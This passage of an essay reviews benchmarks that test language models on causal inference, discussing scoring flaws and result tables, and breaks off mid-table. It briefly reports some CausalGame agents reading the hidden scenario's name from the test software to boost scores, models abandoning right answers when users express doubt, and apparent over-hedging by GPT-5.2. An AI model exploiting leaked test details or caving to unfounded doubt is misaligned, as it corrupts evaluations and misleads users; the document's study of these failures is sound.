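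GPT-5's estimates were much better than its specifications. The median error was 15.8%, only about 1% of the estimates pointed in the opposite direction, and 82% (about 142) fell within the reference analysis's confidence interval. Only 52 specifications were fully correct, so at least 90 flawed specifications still led to estimates within that interval.

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in the details of research design, not in computation. I would add that some of those details don't change the estimate. A model may run the right regression and then describe the result as the effect on everyone, when it is the effect on people who responded to a letter. The estimate would be correct, but a government relying on the description could badly misjudge the effect of making the policy compulsory. Other mismatches may be harmless, and a score that counts only perfect specifications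 doesn't distinguish them from the serious ones.

### Choosing controls, and designing without data

*CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, contains about 300 questions drawn from published studies, textbook examples and simulations. Across four styles of prompt, GPT-5-mini's F1 score for choosing the method averaged 54 on the published studies and 82 on each of the other two types. Real data files have more variables, need more cleaning and come from more complicated designs. Models are also most likely to have read about the textbook examples, but that can't explain the equally high score on simulated data.

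Controls were a weak point here too. On the real studies, four OpenAI models picked the right outcome at least 92% of the time and the right treatment at least 77%, but their accuracy on controls was 49% to 55%. Models also tended to default to ordinary regression. A regression that leaves out severity repeats the hospital's mistake, and choosing different controls can't fix it if nobody recorded severity.

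In *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model reads about a policy and its setting and proposes a study, without being given a data file. This is closer to how research begins, since somebody has to decide what data to collect. The benchmark covers 744 published studies, but the main results use only the 74 published in 2025, to limit how much models can rely on memory. A grader compares each proposal with the published design and awards up to 45 points, with partial credit.

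GPT-5.1 scored highest of the 12 models overall, with 57.8% of the points, but got only 49.3% for identifying the type of design. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on that part, with 54.1%. Of the 74 published studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, so always proposing it would have been right 57% of the time, more than any single model.

This doesn't mean that the program designs better studies. Researchers could often study the same tax cut by difference-in-differences or by building an artificial comparison region out of several real ones. The choice depends on what data exist, and the model doesn't have that information. A low score therefore shows that models often choose a different design from the published study. The benchmark can't measure how often the models' designs would have failed, because nobody carries them out.

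### When a published estimate is the right answer

Competent analysts can reach different results from the same data, which is a problem for every benchmark built on real studies. In the best-known demonstration, a 2018 study that *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) cites, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on football referees. Twenty teams found that players with darker skin were significantly more likely to get red cards, and nine did not.

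In CausalPitfalls, Du and colleagues gave models data on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures revealed a bias in favour of men. Their correct answer, which follows a statistics textbook, is that the data show no significant evidence of bias in any discipline after correcting for multiple comparisons. But the data come from a paper, published in a leading journal, whose title states that gender contributes to funding success. A benchmark that took its gold answers from published papers would have marked the opposite conclusion correct.

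Even when analysts agree on the design, a benchmark's builders have to decide how close an estimate must be to the reference value to count as correct. Acharya and colleagues accept an effect within 5%. One of their questions, on the return to education, draws on a study by the economist David Card that uses living near a college as the instrument. The reference estimate is 0.132, or roughly 13% higher wages per year of schooling, with a standard error of 0.049, so answers between 0.125 and 0.139 count as correct. An analyst who chose slightly different controls and got 0.145 would fail, although that estimate differs from the reference by only about a quarter of the standard error.

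Sawarni and colleagues report, among other measures, whether an estimate falls within the reference confidence interval. Applied to Card's study, that rule would accept anything from about 0.04 to 0.23. A bad analysis, such as an ordinary regression that ignored people's ability, could pass if it gave 0.075. When the data are noisy, a loose tolerance doesn't separate good designs from bad ones, but tightening it would penalize reasonable differences between analysts. This is a strong reason to score the design separately.

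The evaluator can also multiply an answer by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, whichever brings it closest to the reference. This avoids penalizing an answer that gives 5 percentage points as 5 instead of 0.05, but it would also avoid penalizing one that was wrong by a factor of ten.

Extracting answers from papers introduces further errors. *CausalVerify* (2026), which tests estimation once the design is fixed, took the labels for its real papers from a consensus of language models, including some of the models it tested. In a blind audit, agreement on the direction of the effects had a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

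An experiment can supply a better target. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) uses a classic study of job training, in which an experiment found that the training raised earnings by $1,794. The agent, a language model that can run code, gets only non-experimental data and has to recover that figure by adjusting for confounders. Because the figure is well known, the researchers also disguise the data by resampling the rows, renaming the columns and shifting the trained workers' earnings, so that an agent that recited $1,794 would be wrong.

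### Simulated worlds with realistic data

Simulation avoids the disagreement between analysts because it provides exact answers. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) combines simulation with work that resembles a data scientist's ordinary tasks. Its generator samples a causal graph and a set of equations. A language model then turns the graph into a story about a realistic subject, and checks compare the story with the graph. The agent receives the story and a data file, but not the equations.

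In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil drainage affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has measured it. The agent must either choose which variables to leave out when adjusting for confounders, answer that adjustment can't work, or answer that the data can't determine the effect at all.

Like the letters to voters, the subsidy could at best serve as an instrument for estimating the effect on fields that farmers irrigated because of it. The question concerns the average effect on all fields, which the graph alone doesn't determine. Leban and colleagues found that the most common reasoning error was to claim that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable, usually because the story contained an instrument.

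The data are deliberately imperfect. In many files, several noisy readings replace an important variable such as erosion, and the true values appear in only a small set of calibration rows, 4% of the main data in the hardest version. The generator picks these rows to cover the whole range of each variable, which weakens the correlations between variables. If erosion is one of the noisy variables, an agent that estimates the effect from the calibration rows alone will underestimate it, even if its arithmetic is correct. The agent should instead use those rows to learn how the readings relate to the true values, and then analyse the full file.

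Leban and colleagues gave 12 agents a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks, whose mix of graphs and variables follows that of real datasets, and a harder exam of 200 tasks. Each agent took both exams three times. In the table, "decisions" is the percentage of tasks with a definite answer that the agent got right. For some of these tasks, the right answer is to decline to give an estimate. "Error" is the typical size of the agent's numerical errors relative to the scale of the quantity being estimated. The overall score combines these two measures with penalties for bad confidence intervals, and a lower score is better.

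| Agent | Realistic: decisions | Error | Overall | Hard: decisions | Error | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 90.4 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 73.0 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 83.9 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 85.4 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 69.0 | 0.44 | 1.42 |
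| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 47.4 | 1.02 | 1.59 |

Models that make good decisions don't always make good estimates. GPT-5.5 had one of the best decision scores on the realistic exam but came eleventh overall because its estimates were poor. Claude Fable 5.1's decision scores on the realistic and hard exams aren't directly comparable. Its provider's safety filter blocked some of the realistic tasks, which counted as failures, while Leban and colleagues built the hard exam without stories that triggered the filter, so its higher score there is misleading.

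GPT-6 Astra made the best decisions on both exams, yet three agents beat it overall on the hard one. Much of this is due to the scoring formula, which penalizes a wrong decision by at most one point before averaging but a bad interval by up to ten. Numerical tasks made up less than half of the hard exam but account for about 94% of Astra's score there. Readers who mainly want to know whether an effect can be estimated can use the decisions column instead of the ranking.

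When asked to work out the causal graph from the story, the agents got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts, which is good evidence that the stories are clear. Real research differs mainly in that no document lists every cause of soil erosion, and the analyst has to defend the graph against people who would draw it differently. CausalDS tests identification given the graph, which is the more mechanical half of the problem, and the models still often got it wrong. Even those that answered nearly all the identifiable questions correctly declined to answer only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

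Every agent did worst on confidence intervals. Intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so less often on both exams. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred close to the truth but too narrow. In those cases the agents, like the hospital's analyst, reported far more certainty than the data justified, though their estimates, unlike the analyst's, were roughly right.

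## Finding causes by experiment

A question such as "Does the treatment raise the recovery rate?" specifies what to test. An experimenter can treat one group, leave another untreated and compare their recovery rates. But suppose a hospital's recovery rate has fallen and nobody knows why. The cause could be a new drug supplier, a staffing change, an infection or many other things, and there isn't time to test them all. The experimenter has to choose which trial to run, and someone who is good at interpreting trials could still choose badly.

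A benchmark with a fixed set of data can't test how an agent chooses experiments, because the results of most possible experiments aren't in the data. A hidden structural causal model, like the one behind ACED's greenhouse, can produce the result of any experiment the agent asks for. The benchmark can also use the model to grade any action, including ones the agent tried but didn't recommend. CausalDS also hides its equations, but it gives the agent a finished data file.

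### The repair suite

Chen and colleagues built ACED, which has a repair suite and a query suite. The repair suite consists of the failing production systems described earlier, each with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. A few of the controls, called levers, act on the cause of the problem. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing.

The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, run code on its data, or submit an answer. It has 15 experiments and 32 turns. At each turn it sees the situation report, the result of its last action and the notes it wrote on the previous turn. It can get older results only from those notes or by running code on the stored data.

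The score depends on a true objective that the agent never sees. The agent sees a reported outcome instead, which usually follows the true objective but can be misleading. Write U(a) for the expected true objective after action a, and a* for the best fix found by a search over single controls and combinations of up to three. Then

benefit of a = max(0, [U(a) − U(no action)] / [U(a*) − U(no action)])

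Doing nothing scores 0, as does making things worse, and the best fix scores 1. A recommendation passes at 0.9 or more.

The agent must also explain the fault. It names a signal that marks the hidden cause, lists the decoys (signals associated with the outcome only through confounding), and says whether each lever raises or lowers the true objective. The marker and each lever's direction are scored as right or wrong. The score for the decoy list is the number of signals it shares with the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either list. The explanation passes if the average of these scores is at least 0.8. Chen and colleagues count a world as accepted only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

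### One greenhouse, from measurement to fix

In one world, a greenhouse yields about 690 grams per square metre per week. Irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day, when the best setting is 25.6. The shortfall causes a nutrient problem that the agent can't observe, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Dead leaf tissue is the marker. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are decoys, because a hidden difference between planting cohorts affects both them and the yield. A successful investigation could go like this:

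1. Measure 400 units. Yield is associated with dead leaf tissue, canopy temperature and soil moisture, but this doesn't show which of them matter.
2. Raise irrigation to 18 pulses and change nothing else. Yield rises and leaf damage falls, so irrigation is a lever.
3. Try one of the three leaf treatments. Yield rises again, but the treatment relieves the damage without removing its cause, so an agent that stopped here would probably recover only part of the loss.
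4. Try irrigation at 22, 26 and 30 pulses to find the best dose.
5. Recommend about 26 pulses, name dead leaf tissue as the marker and canopy temperature and soil moisture as decoys, and say that more irrigation helps.

The best setting raises a typical unit's yield to about 1,040 grams. If we treat that as the average, a fix that raised the yield to 970 grams would recover 280 of the possible 350 grams and fail with a score of 0.8. To pass, it would have to raise the yield to 1,005 grams.

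The explanation check penalizes a wrong marker more than a missed decoy. With one lever and two decoys, an agent that missed one decoy but got everything else right would score (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.83, and pass. An agent that named the wrong marker could score at most 0.67.

### Which systems the models could repair

Twelve models each tried 54 worlds, six for each of nine causal structures. GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%, averaged over three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 13% and 11% in single runs, and every other model scored below 4%.

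The table shows how often the three leading models found a working fix, whether or not they explained it. The figures for Opus come from a larger set of 540 worlds.

| Structure | What misleads the agent | What the fix requires | Astra | Sol | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A confounded signal looks causal | Acting on the setting upstream | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Selection | The records leave out some units | Comparing experiments, not records | 56% | 50% | 58% |
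| Confounded reversal | The association points the wrong way | Moving the lever against the association | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Instrument only | The cause is hidden | Finding the one setting that reaches it | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Surrogate trap | A control changes only the reported outcome | Ignoring that control | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Dose window | Too much is as bad as too little | Finding the best dose | 72% | 61% | 37% |
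| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly together | Combining them | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Competing causes | Each cause explains part of the loss | Fixing both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another | Treating by subgroup, and fixing a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts. Models may fail on these two structures for the same reason, since both involve a second, independent cause. In three of the hidden-subtype worlds, Opus wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroups but left out the other fix. The difficulty can't just be using two controls at once, because the GPT-6 models solved at least half of the synergy worlds. Perhaps an agent keeps searching when a single control does little, but stops when fixing one cause brings a clear improvement.

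The pass mark also excludes partial success, so an agent that fixed one of two causes and recovered 60% of the loss would fail, just like an agent that did nothing. The near-zero pass rates show that models rarely finish these repairs, but their advice could still be useful.

### A short script does about as well

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple procedure that uses no language model. It measures one batch, ranks the settings by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of one or two of them. It fixed 52.8% of the 540 worlds, while Opus fixed 36.5%. On the smaller set, it came just behind Astra, which fixed 53%.

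The script solved no world with competing causes or hidden subtypes, so it must have fixed about 68% of the rest. It has some advantages over the agents, since it keeps all its data in memory and its writers knew how the worlds were built, but its explanations of the fault are poor. Even so, a model can apparently reach a 50% fix rate on this suite just by looking for correlations and testing them.

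### Where the investigations stop

Chen and colleagues could use the hidden model to grade every experiment, so they could find where each investigation went wrong. The table shows the percentage of worlds in which a model reached each stage in its first run.

| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
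| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 43 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always tested a lever. Their failures mostly came afterwards, when they got the dose wrong or left out another control. Opus more often failed to test any lever in the helpful direction, but when it did test one that way, it usually went on to find a working fix. Gemini tested levers in the helpful direction more often than Opus but almost never found a working fix.

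Across all the models, an agent that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with an acceptable explanation.

### Notes, memory and luck

Some of the failures may come from poor note-keeping. When Chen and colleagues let agents see the whole conversation, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and the rate for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, rose from 4% to 19%. Opus fixed 52% of the worlds, up from 39%, but its explanations hardly improved. Sol and Haiku showed no clear benefit.

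These differences are less convincing given how much identical runs vary. Sol was accepted in 43%, 22% and 31% of the same worlds across three identical runs. The statistical test that gave p = 0.02 for Astra's improvement gave p = 0.003 for the drop between Sol's first two runs. Astra's 56% with memory is higher than the results of all three of its ordinary runs (41%, 48% and 39%), so memory probably helps it, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

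More experiments also seemed to help Opus. Its acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30% when it had 30 experiments instead of 15.

### When the question is already posed

In the query suite, agents have four turns to answer a specific causal question about a hidden world. One part has 50 yes-or-no questions. The main part has 60 decisions and ten questions that ask for all the causes or all the effects of a variable. In one decision, the agent must find a way to detect disorders earlier without causing more false alarms. The answer is an expanded metabolic test, which raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false alarms almost unchanged.

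Chen and colleagues ran each model in three ways. The "active" agent requests samples and reads summaries of them, the "code" agent can also analyse the samples with programs, and the "modular" agent handles planning, analysis, interpretation and experiment design in separate stages. The table shows scores on the main part, in per cent, and acceptance in the repair suite.

| Model | Active | Code | Modular | Repair suite |
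|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83 | 86 | 94 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86 | 89 | 91 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 79 | 90 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 77 | 47 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64 | 77 | 41 | 43 |

Gemini scores near the top of the query suite but repaired almost nothing in the repair suite. Astra leads the repair suite, but its modular form scores near the bottom of the query suite. Much of the gap between Astra's two rankings comes from how the agent was set up, so these results don't establish that answering causal questions and investigating causes are unrelated abilities.

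With the code agent, whose set-up is closest to the repair suite's, Astra scored 77% and Gemini 79%. The results by type of decision imply that Astra got 49 of the 60 decisions right and Gemini 48. Gemini's small lead came entirely from the list questions, where it got seven right and Astra five. With the modular agent, Astra got only 28 decisions right. On decisions where any good enough action is correct, it fell from 12 out of 12 to 3 out of 12. Since Astra can answer these questions, something about the modular agent lowers its score.

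Astra's modular agent got one of the ten list questions right. An agent that always answered "none" would have got seven right, because seven of the questions have no causes or effects to list.

Rejected requests could also put non-Claude models at a disadvantage. A program that uses Claude Opus 4.6 to interpret agents' requests accepted 93.8% of those from Claude models but 79.4% of those from other models. Each rejection uses up one of the agent's four turns. If an agent makes three requests and rejections are independent, a Claude agent has a 17% chance of losing at least one turn, while the average non-Claude agent has a 50% chance. Neither Astra nor Gemini is a Claude model, so rejections can help explain why Astra did worse only if its requests were rejected more often than Gemini's.

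The query suite also has faults. One task has no correct answer, and in 66 of the 70 worlds the data summaries omit any state called "None" because the software reads that word as a missing value. If "None" means no treatment, the agent loses the natural baseline for comparison. These faults affect every model, though perhaps not equally.

Gemini's half of the reversal is harder to explain away. It did well on posed questions with all three agents, but that didn't predict success at repair, where it fixed only one world in 54. Its output limit in the repair suite was shorter than Astra's and Opus's, but Haiku had the same limit as Gemini and fixed a third of the worlds. Seeing the full conversation helped Qwen3.8-27B a great deal, but nobody tested Gemini that way, so poor note-keeping may still explain part of its failure.

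### Similar results from other hidden worlds

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) also found that agents can succeed without understanding the system. The agent studies records of crystals, experiments on one crystal and predicts the resonance frequency of another. With six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from the records alone, but its causal graph had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it could also experiment, the graph's F1 score rose to 0.80, but the accuracy of its predictions fell to 80%.

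This isn't surprising, because predicting a frequency from a crystal's other properties is a question about association, which an agent can answer with a good formula without knowing which property causes which. ACED's repairs require intervention, so its gap between fixing and explaining is more informative.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem, in which the agent designs drones but sees damage only on the ones that return. Working antennas give drones away to the enemy, so most survivors have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna therefore gets more drones shot down, even though the visible damage makes it look sensible. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, achieved 68.0% survival, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Submitting the original design unchanged gave 49.0%, and random designs gave 52.0%.

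Only 5% to 7% of the CausalGame sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. The language models that graded the reports agreed only moderately on that part, so the exact figure is doubtful. Some agents also abandoned a good design after finding it, which seldom happened in ACED. Noise may explain the difference. An agent that divides its 200 drones equally among ten trials has 20 in each, while ACED's batches have 400 units. With 20 drones, a survival rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points.

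The test software must also not reveal details of the hidden world to the agents. Some CausalGame agents found the scenario's name in the software, and one worked out from the name alone that conditions would change before the final test. Access to the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 points, and the team later removed the name.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that choosing experiments is the difficult part. Its agents must find the direct causes of an outcome. In the earlier chain, where exposure to a virus leads to infection and infection leads to a positive test, changing exposure changes the test result, but only through infection. To learn that exposure isn't a direct cause, the agent has to change exposure while holding infection fixed.

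Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds when it was given controlled experiments, which held the other variables fixed, and in 9 when it was given uncontrolled ones. When it had to design its own experiments, it never held the other variables fixed in 15 attempts, even though it was shown the true causal graph. A budget 125 times larger raised its success rate on the full task from 17% to 78%, but it still rarely ran a controlled experiment. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to, and in one comparison it found the right causes every time.

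Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to the design of experiments rather than to inference. That figure depends partly on how they count errors. They assign each error to the earliest step that failed, so an agent that never tests a variable cannot misread the result. They also count a variable as untested if the agent judged it from observational data alone. The comparison between 14 and 9 is better evidence, though it concerns only one model.

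Supplying experiments had more mixed results in CausaLab. Giving GPT-5-mini a good set of interventions raised its accuracy from 48% to 90% with four variables, but made its causal graphs worse. Well-chosen experiments therefore helped models get the answer in both benchmarks, but helped them recover the structure only in the other one. This difference may arise because CausaLab's score covers every arrow in the graph. CausaLab's agents also stopped too early, leaving about half of their experiments unused. Telling them to check their theory against the data before answering raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

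A simple procedure also did well in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026). The procedure, which combined the PC algorithm with a basic rule for choosing interventions, scored 42.7% for finding arrows, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22.9% for GPT-5.4 and 23.6% for random graphs. Sonnet beat the procedure when samples were smallest. The models had no general access to code, and neither is among the strongest now, so this is weaker evidence about current systems than ACED's results.

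### Knowledge that doesn't help

Because ACED assigns causal roles at random, irrigation may be the lever in one greenhouse and do nothing in the next. This stops models from relying on recalled answers, but it also makes background knowledge useless. With 25 controls and 15 experiments, an agent can't test every control separately, so it has to choose which to test first. A grower would start with water, nutrients and light, which would usually save time in a real greenhouse. In ACED, this is no better than picking controls at random and worse than following the correlations, so an agent that trusts its knowledge over the data will do badly.

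Other benchmarks let agents use prior knowledge. *PhysGym* (2025) varies how much an agent knows before it runs simulated physics experiments, and reports that this knowledge matters most on the hardest problems. Wen and Liu (2026) built *Autonomous Science Bench* from published laboratory results, so knowledge of real chemistry and biology applies. They had to stop this knowledge from replacing the experiments. In a search for magnetic alloys, choosing mixtures close to one recommended in the literature found 39 of the 60 best, so they changed the scoring to also require good alloys from a separate region. The best agent succeeded in 72% of trials across their six projects. But those projects reward finding good designs and predicting new ones, which an agent can do without working out what causes what.

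Chen and colleagues suggest building repair worlds in which knowledge narrows the search without revealing the answer. An easier experiment would be to run the existing worlds with meaningless names. If the scores rose, the realistic names must have been misleading the models, and part of what looks like poor experimenting would be sensible knowledge applied in a world where it doesn't hold.

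## Questions the evidence does not settle

Sometimes the correct answer to a causal question is that the evidence doesn't settle it. For example, the hospital's records can't show whether treatment would probably have saved the severely ill patient who went untreated and did not recover. A good answer also names the missing information, which here is whether the treatment ever harms anyone.

A question is underdetermined when at least two causal models are consistent with everything the item states but give different answers. Calling a claim underdetermined is different from calling it false, but some benchmarks use one label for both, as Corr2Cause does with "invalid".

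A test that accepts only "yes" or "no" can't measure whether a model recognises questions the evidence does not settle. A model that recognised the problem with the patient's case would still have to pick an answer, and its score would look like that of a model that had guessed. If the test leaves these questions out, it doesn't penalise a model for never saying that the evidence is insufficient.

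A benchmark that lets models decline to answer also needs questions that do have answers. If every question were underdetermined, a program that always declined would get full marks, yet it would be useless to a hospital that had run a good trial and wanted to know whether to act on it. CausalDS includes both kinds of question.

### Separate scores for accepting and rejecting

*CausalT5K* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,147 short scenarios from ten domains, such as medicine, law and sport, each with a causal claim for the model to judge. Some claims rest on a sound design, such as a lottery or a randomised trial. Others are unsound because of a problem such as confounding, survivorship bias or reverse causation. A model's utility is the share of sound claims it accepts, and its safety is the share of unsound claims it rejects.

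Suppose two models and a program that rejects everything each judge 50 sound and 50 unsound claims:

| | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims rejected | Utility | Safety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous model | 45 | 25 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Sceptical model | 25 | 45 | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The two models have the same accuracy but opposite faults. Their accuracy would also change with the mix of sound and unsound claims. If four in five claims a journalist checks are unsound, the sceptical model will be right 82% of the time and the credulous one 58%. Readers can calculate a model's accuracy for any mix from its utility and safety, but not from the 70% figure alone.

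Geng and colleagues also score what they call wise refusal. For full credit, the model must name the trap, ask the question that would resolve the case and decline to endorse the claim. In one scenario, members of an online forum report that an all-meat diet cured their illnesses, and a doctor points out that people who felt worse probably left. A wise refusal might ask how many people left and why. Requiring this is a much better test than accepting a bare "can't tell", because a model that declines everything won't be able to say what is missing. However, the sample scoring code requires the reference question word for word, so if used unchanged it would fail a model that asked the same thing in different words.

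### How students and models wrote the cases

About 120 students wrote the first 920 or so cases as coursework. Language models then wrote new stories around the same causal structures, which brought the total to 7,609. A team of 40 students, mostly from graduate programmes, reviewed the cases with help from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tested each one by looking for another valid reading. Removing near-duplicates left 6,151 cases, and the team kept those that scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. The final agreement between annotators was a kappa of 0.87.

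Some faults remain in the benchmark. The gold answer is "no" for every case on the intervention level, which makes up about three-fifths of the benchmark, so a program that rejects every claim would get all of these labels right, and nobody can calculate a model's utility there. In one of these cases, a college awards scholarships by lottery and the winners enrol full-time more often. The gold answer is "no" to the claim that winning caused the difference, but a true lottery would justify that claim, as stated correctly in the accompanying explanation.

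The difference between "no" and "ambiguous" is also unclear. Geng and colleagues explain that "no" means the evidence is insufficient. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball get better scores but also tend to have more experience, and the gold answer is "ambiguous". In another, people who start wearing blue-light glasses report fewer headaches but may also have cut their screen time, and the gold answer is "no". Both associations are confounded, and a model could easily give either answer in either case.

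### Rejecting sound claims and abandoning right answers

The published experiments used two smaller, earlier sets of cases rather than the full benchmark. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) tested five models on 454 cases annotated by ten graduate students. The table's utility and safety columns come from 50 sound and 50 unsound claims about associations, and its other columns come from 304 intervention cases in which the user challenged the model's first answer.

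| Model | Utility | Safety | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 87.8% | 12.7% | 64.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 61.8% | 20.7% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% | 96.7% | 75.2% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% | 81.6% | 75.8% | 5.4% | 20.7% |

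These early results come from tests Chang ran on old models between 2025 and January 2026, so they include nothing from the GPT-6 generation. The model names are also in doubt, because Geng and colleagues report the same figures for Sonnet under the name Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the sound claims. In one case, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat and the sulphur ignites. Haiku rejected the claim that striking the match caused it to light, because oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary. By that standard, almost nothing would have a cause. The 95% confidence intervals for utility overlap (26% to 55% for Haiku, 45% to 74% for Sonnet), so Haiku may not be worse than Sonnet. Both are clearly below GPT-4 Turbo.

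The user challenged the model's answers, right or wrong, by writing "I suspect your answer may not be accurate" and asking it to think again. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%. A user's doubt is some evidence of a mistake, so changing an answer can be reasonable. But Sonnet was initially wrong in only about one in 30 cases. Even if users challenged every wrong answer, switching would make sense only if they challenged fewer than about one in 29 right answers.

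The data don't fit well with Geng and colleagues' description of these reversals as giving in to social pressure, or with their conclusion that more capable models do it more. Chang tested social pressure separately, with a user who argued for the flawed conclusion and mentioned that colleagues agreed, and most models' answers hardly changed. GPT-5.2, the newest of the five models, abandoned the fewest right answers.

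Deferring to the user doesn't explain Haiku's results either. Haiku changed about 188 of its 248 right answers but kept 53 of its 56 wrong ones, whereas a model that simply deferred would have changed both. If the right answer was nearly always "flawed", as it is on this level of the full benchmark, Haiku tended to end up at "valid" whatever its first answer was. The prompt also allowed only those two answers, so a model's answer could not show that it had become less confident.

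How much a model yields may also depend on the subject. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) reports that models yielded more than ten times as much on causal tasks as on mathematical ones. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but often can't check a causal judgement that way.

Models can also detect a trap and still endorse the claim. In a test on 1,000 cases, five models recognised the trap 77% to 91% of the time but left about half of the errors they detected uncorrected. Geng and colleagues single out Llama 3.3 70B as the worst at acting on what it detects, because they subtract its rate of uncorrected errors (49.5%) from its detection rate (91.2%) and treat the difference as a shortfall. But that difference should be the rate of corrected errors, and by that measure Llama did best. It also did best if the 49.5% is a share of detected errors only.

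### Answering a question about action with an association

*CausalT5K* is also meant to detect rung collapse, which *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) defines as answering a question on one rung of Pearl's ladder with reasoning from a lower one. Suppose the hospital asks whether to treat everybody. A model that answers no because treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones has used an association to answer a question about an intervention.

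A model's answer alone may not show whether it estimated the causal effect or only compared raw rates, since a model that only compared raw rates would still do well on CLadder's treatment-effect items. To tell the difference, testers need cases in which the association and the effect point in different directions, or a trustworthy record of how the model reasoned.

The early experiments don't measure rung collapse directly. Geng and colleagues cite as evidence the detected but uncorrected errors and the 34% of Haiku's counterfactual answers that invented a mechanism absent from the scenario. But inventing a mechanism is an attempt at causal reasoning, even if a poor one. Counting how often models present a raw comparison as the effect of an action would fit the definition of rung collapse more closely.

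They also report that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" to 92% of the counterfactual questions, meaning that the answer depends on something the scenario leaves out. It rejected only 20% of the unsound counterfactuals, compared with 75% for GPT-4 Turbo. The published figures are inconsistent, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 is as seriously over-cautious as these results suggest. It got 59.5% of the answers right, so if it answered "conditional" 92% of the time, at least 32.5% of its answers must have been wrongly "conditional". The published breakdown of errors attributes only 15% to excessive hedging and 10% to treating the outcome as unknowable. The figures may come from different prompts.

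### When published research overstates causes

Many people use models to summarise research, much of which can't support a causal conclusion. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied what happens when authors draw causal conclusions anyway. Their paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, and the university's Annenberg School for Communication publicised it in October in *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*.

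*Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study that used language models to classify 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which record everything at a single point in time. According to that abstract, 46% of the articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts, and the share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

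In the experiment that followed, according to the news site Silicon Canals, the team recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Most of them read one of 28 real abstracts in one of four versions, then summarised the study in their own words. GPT-4.1 summarised the same texts. The table shows how many summaries made a causal claim.

| Version of the abstract | Readers | GPT-4.1 |
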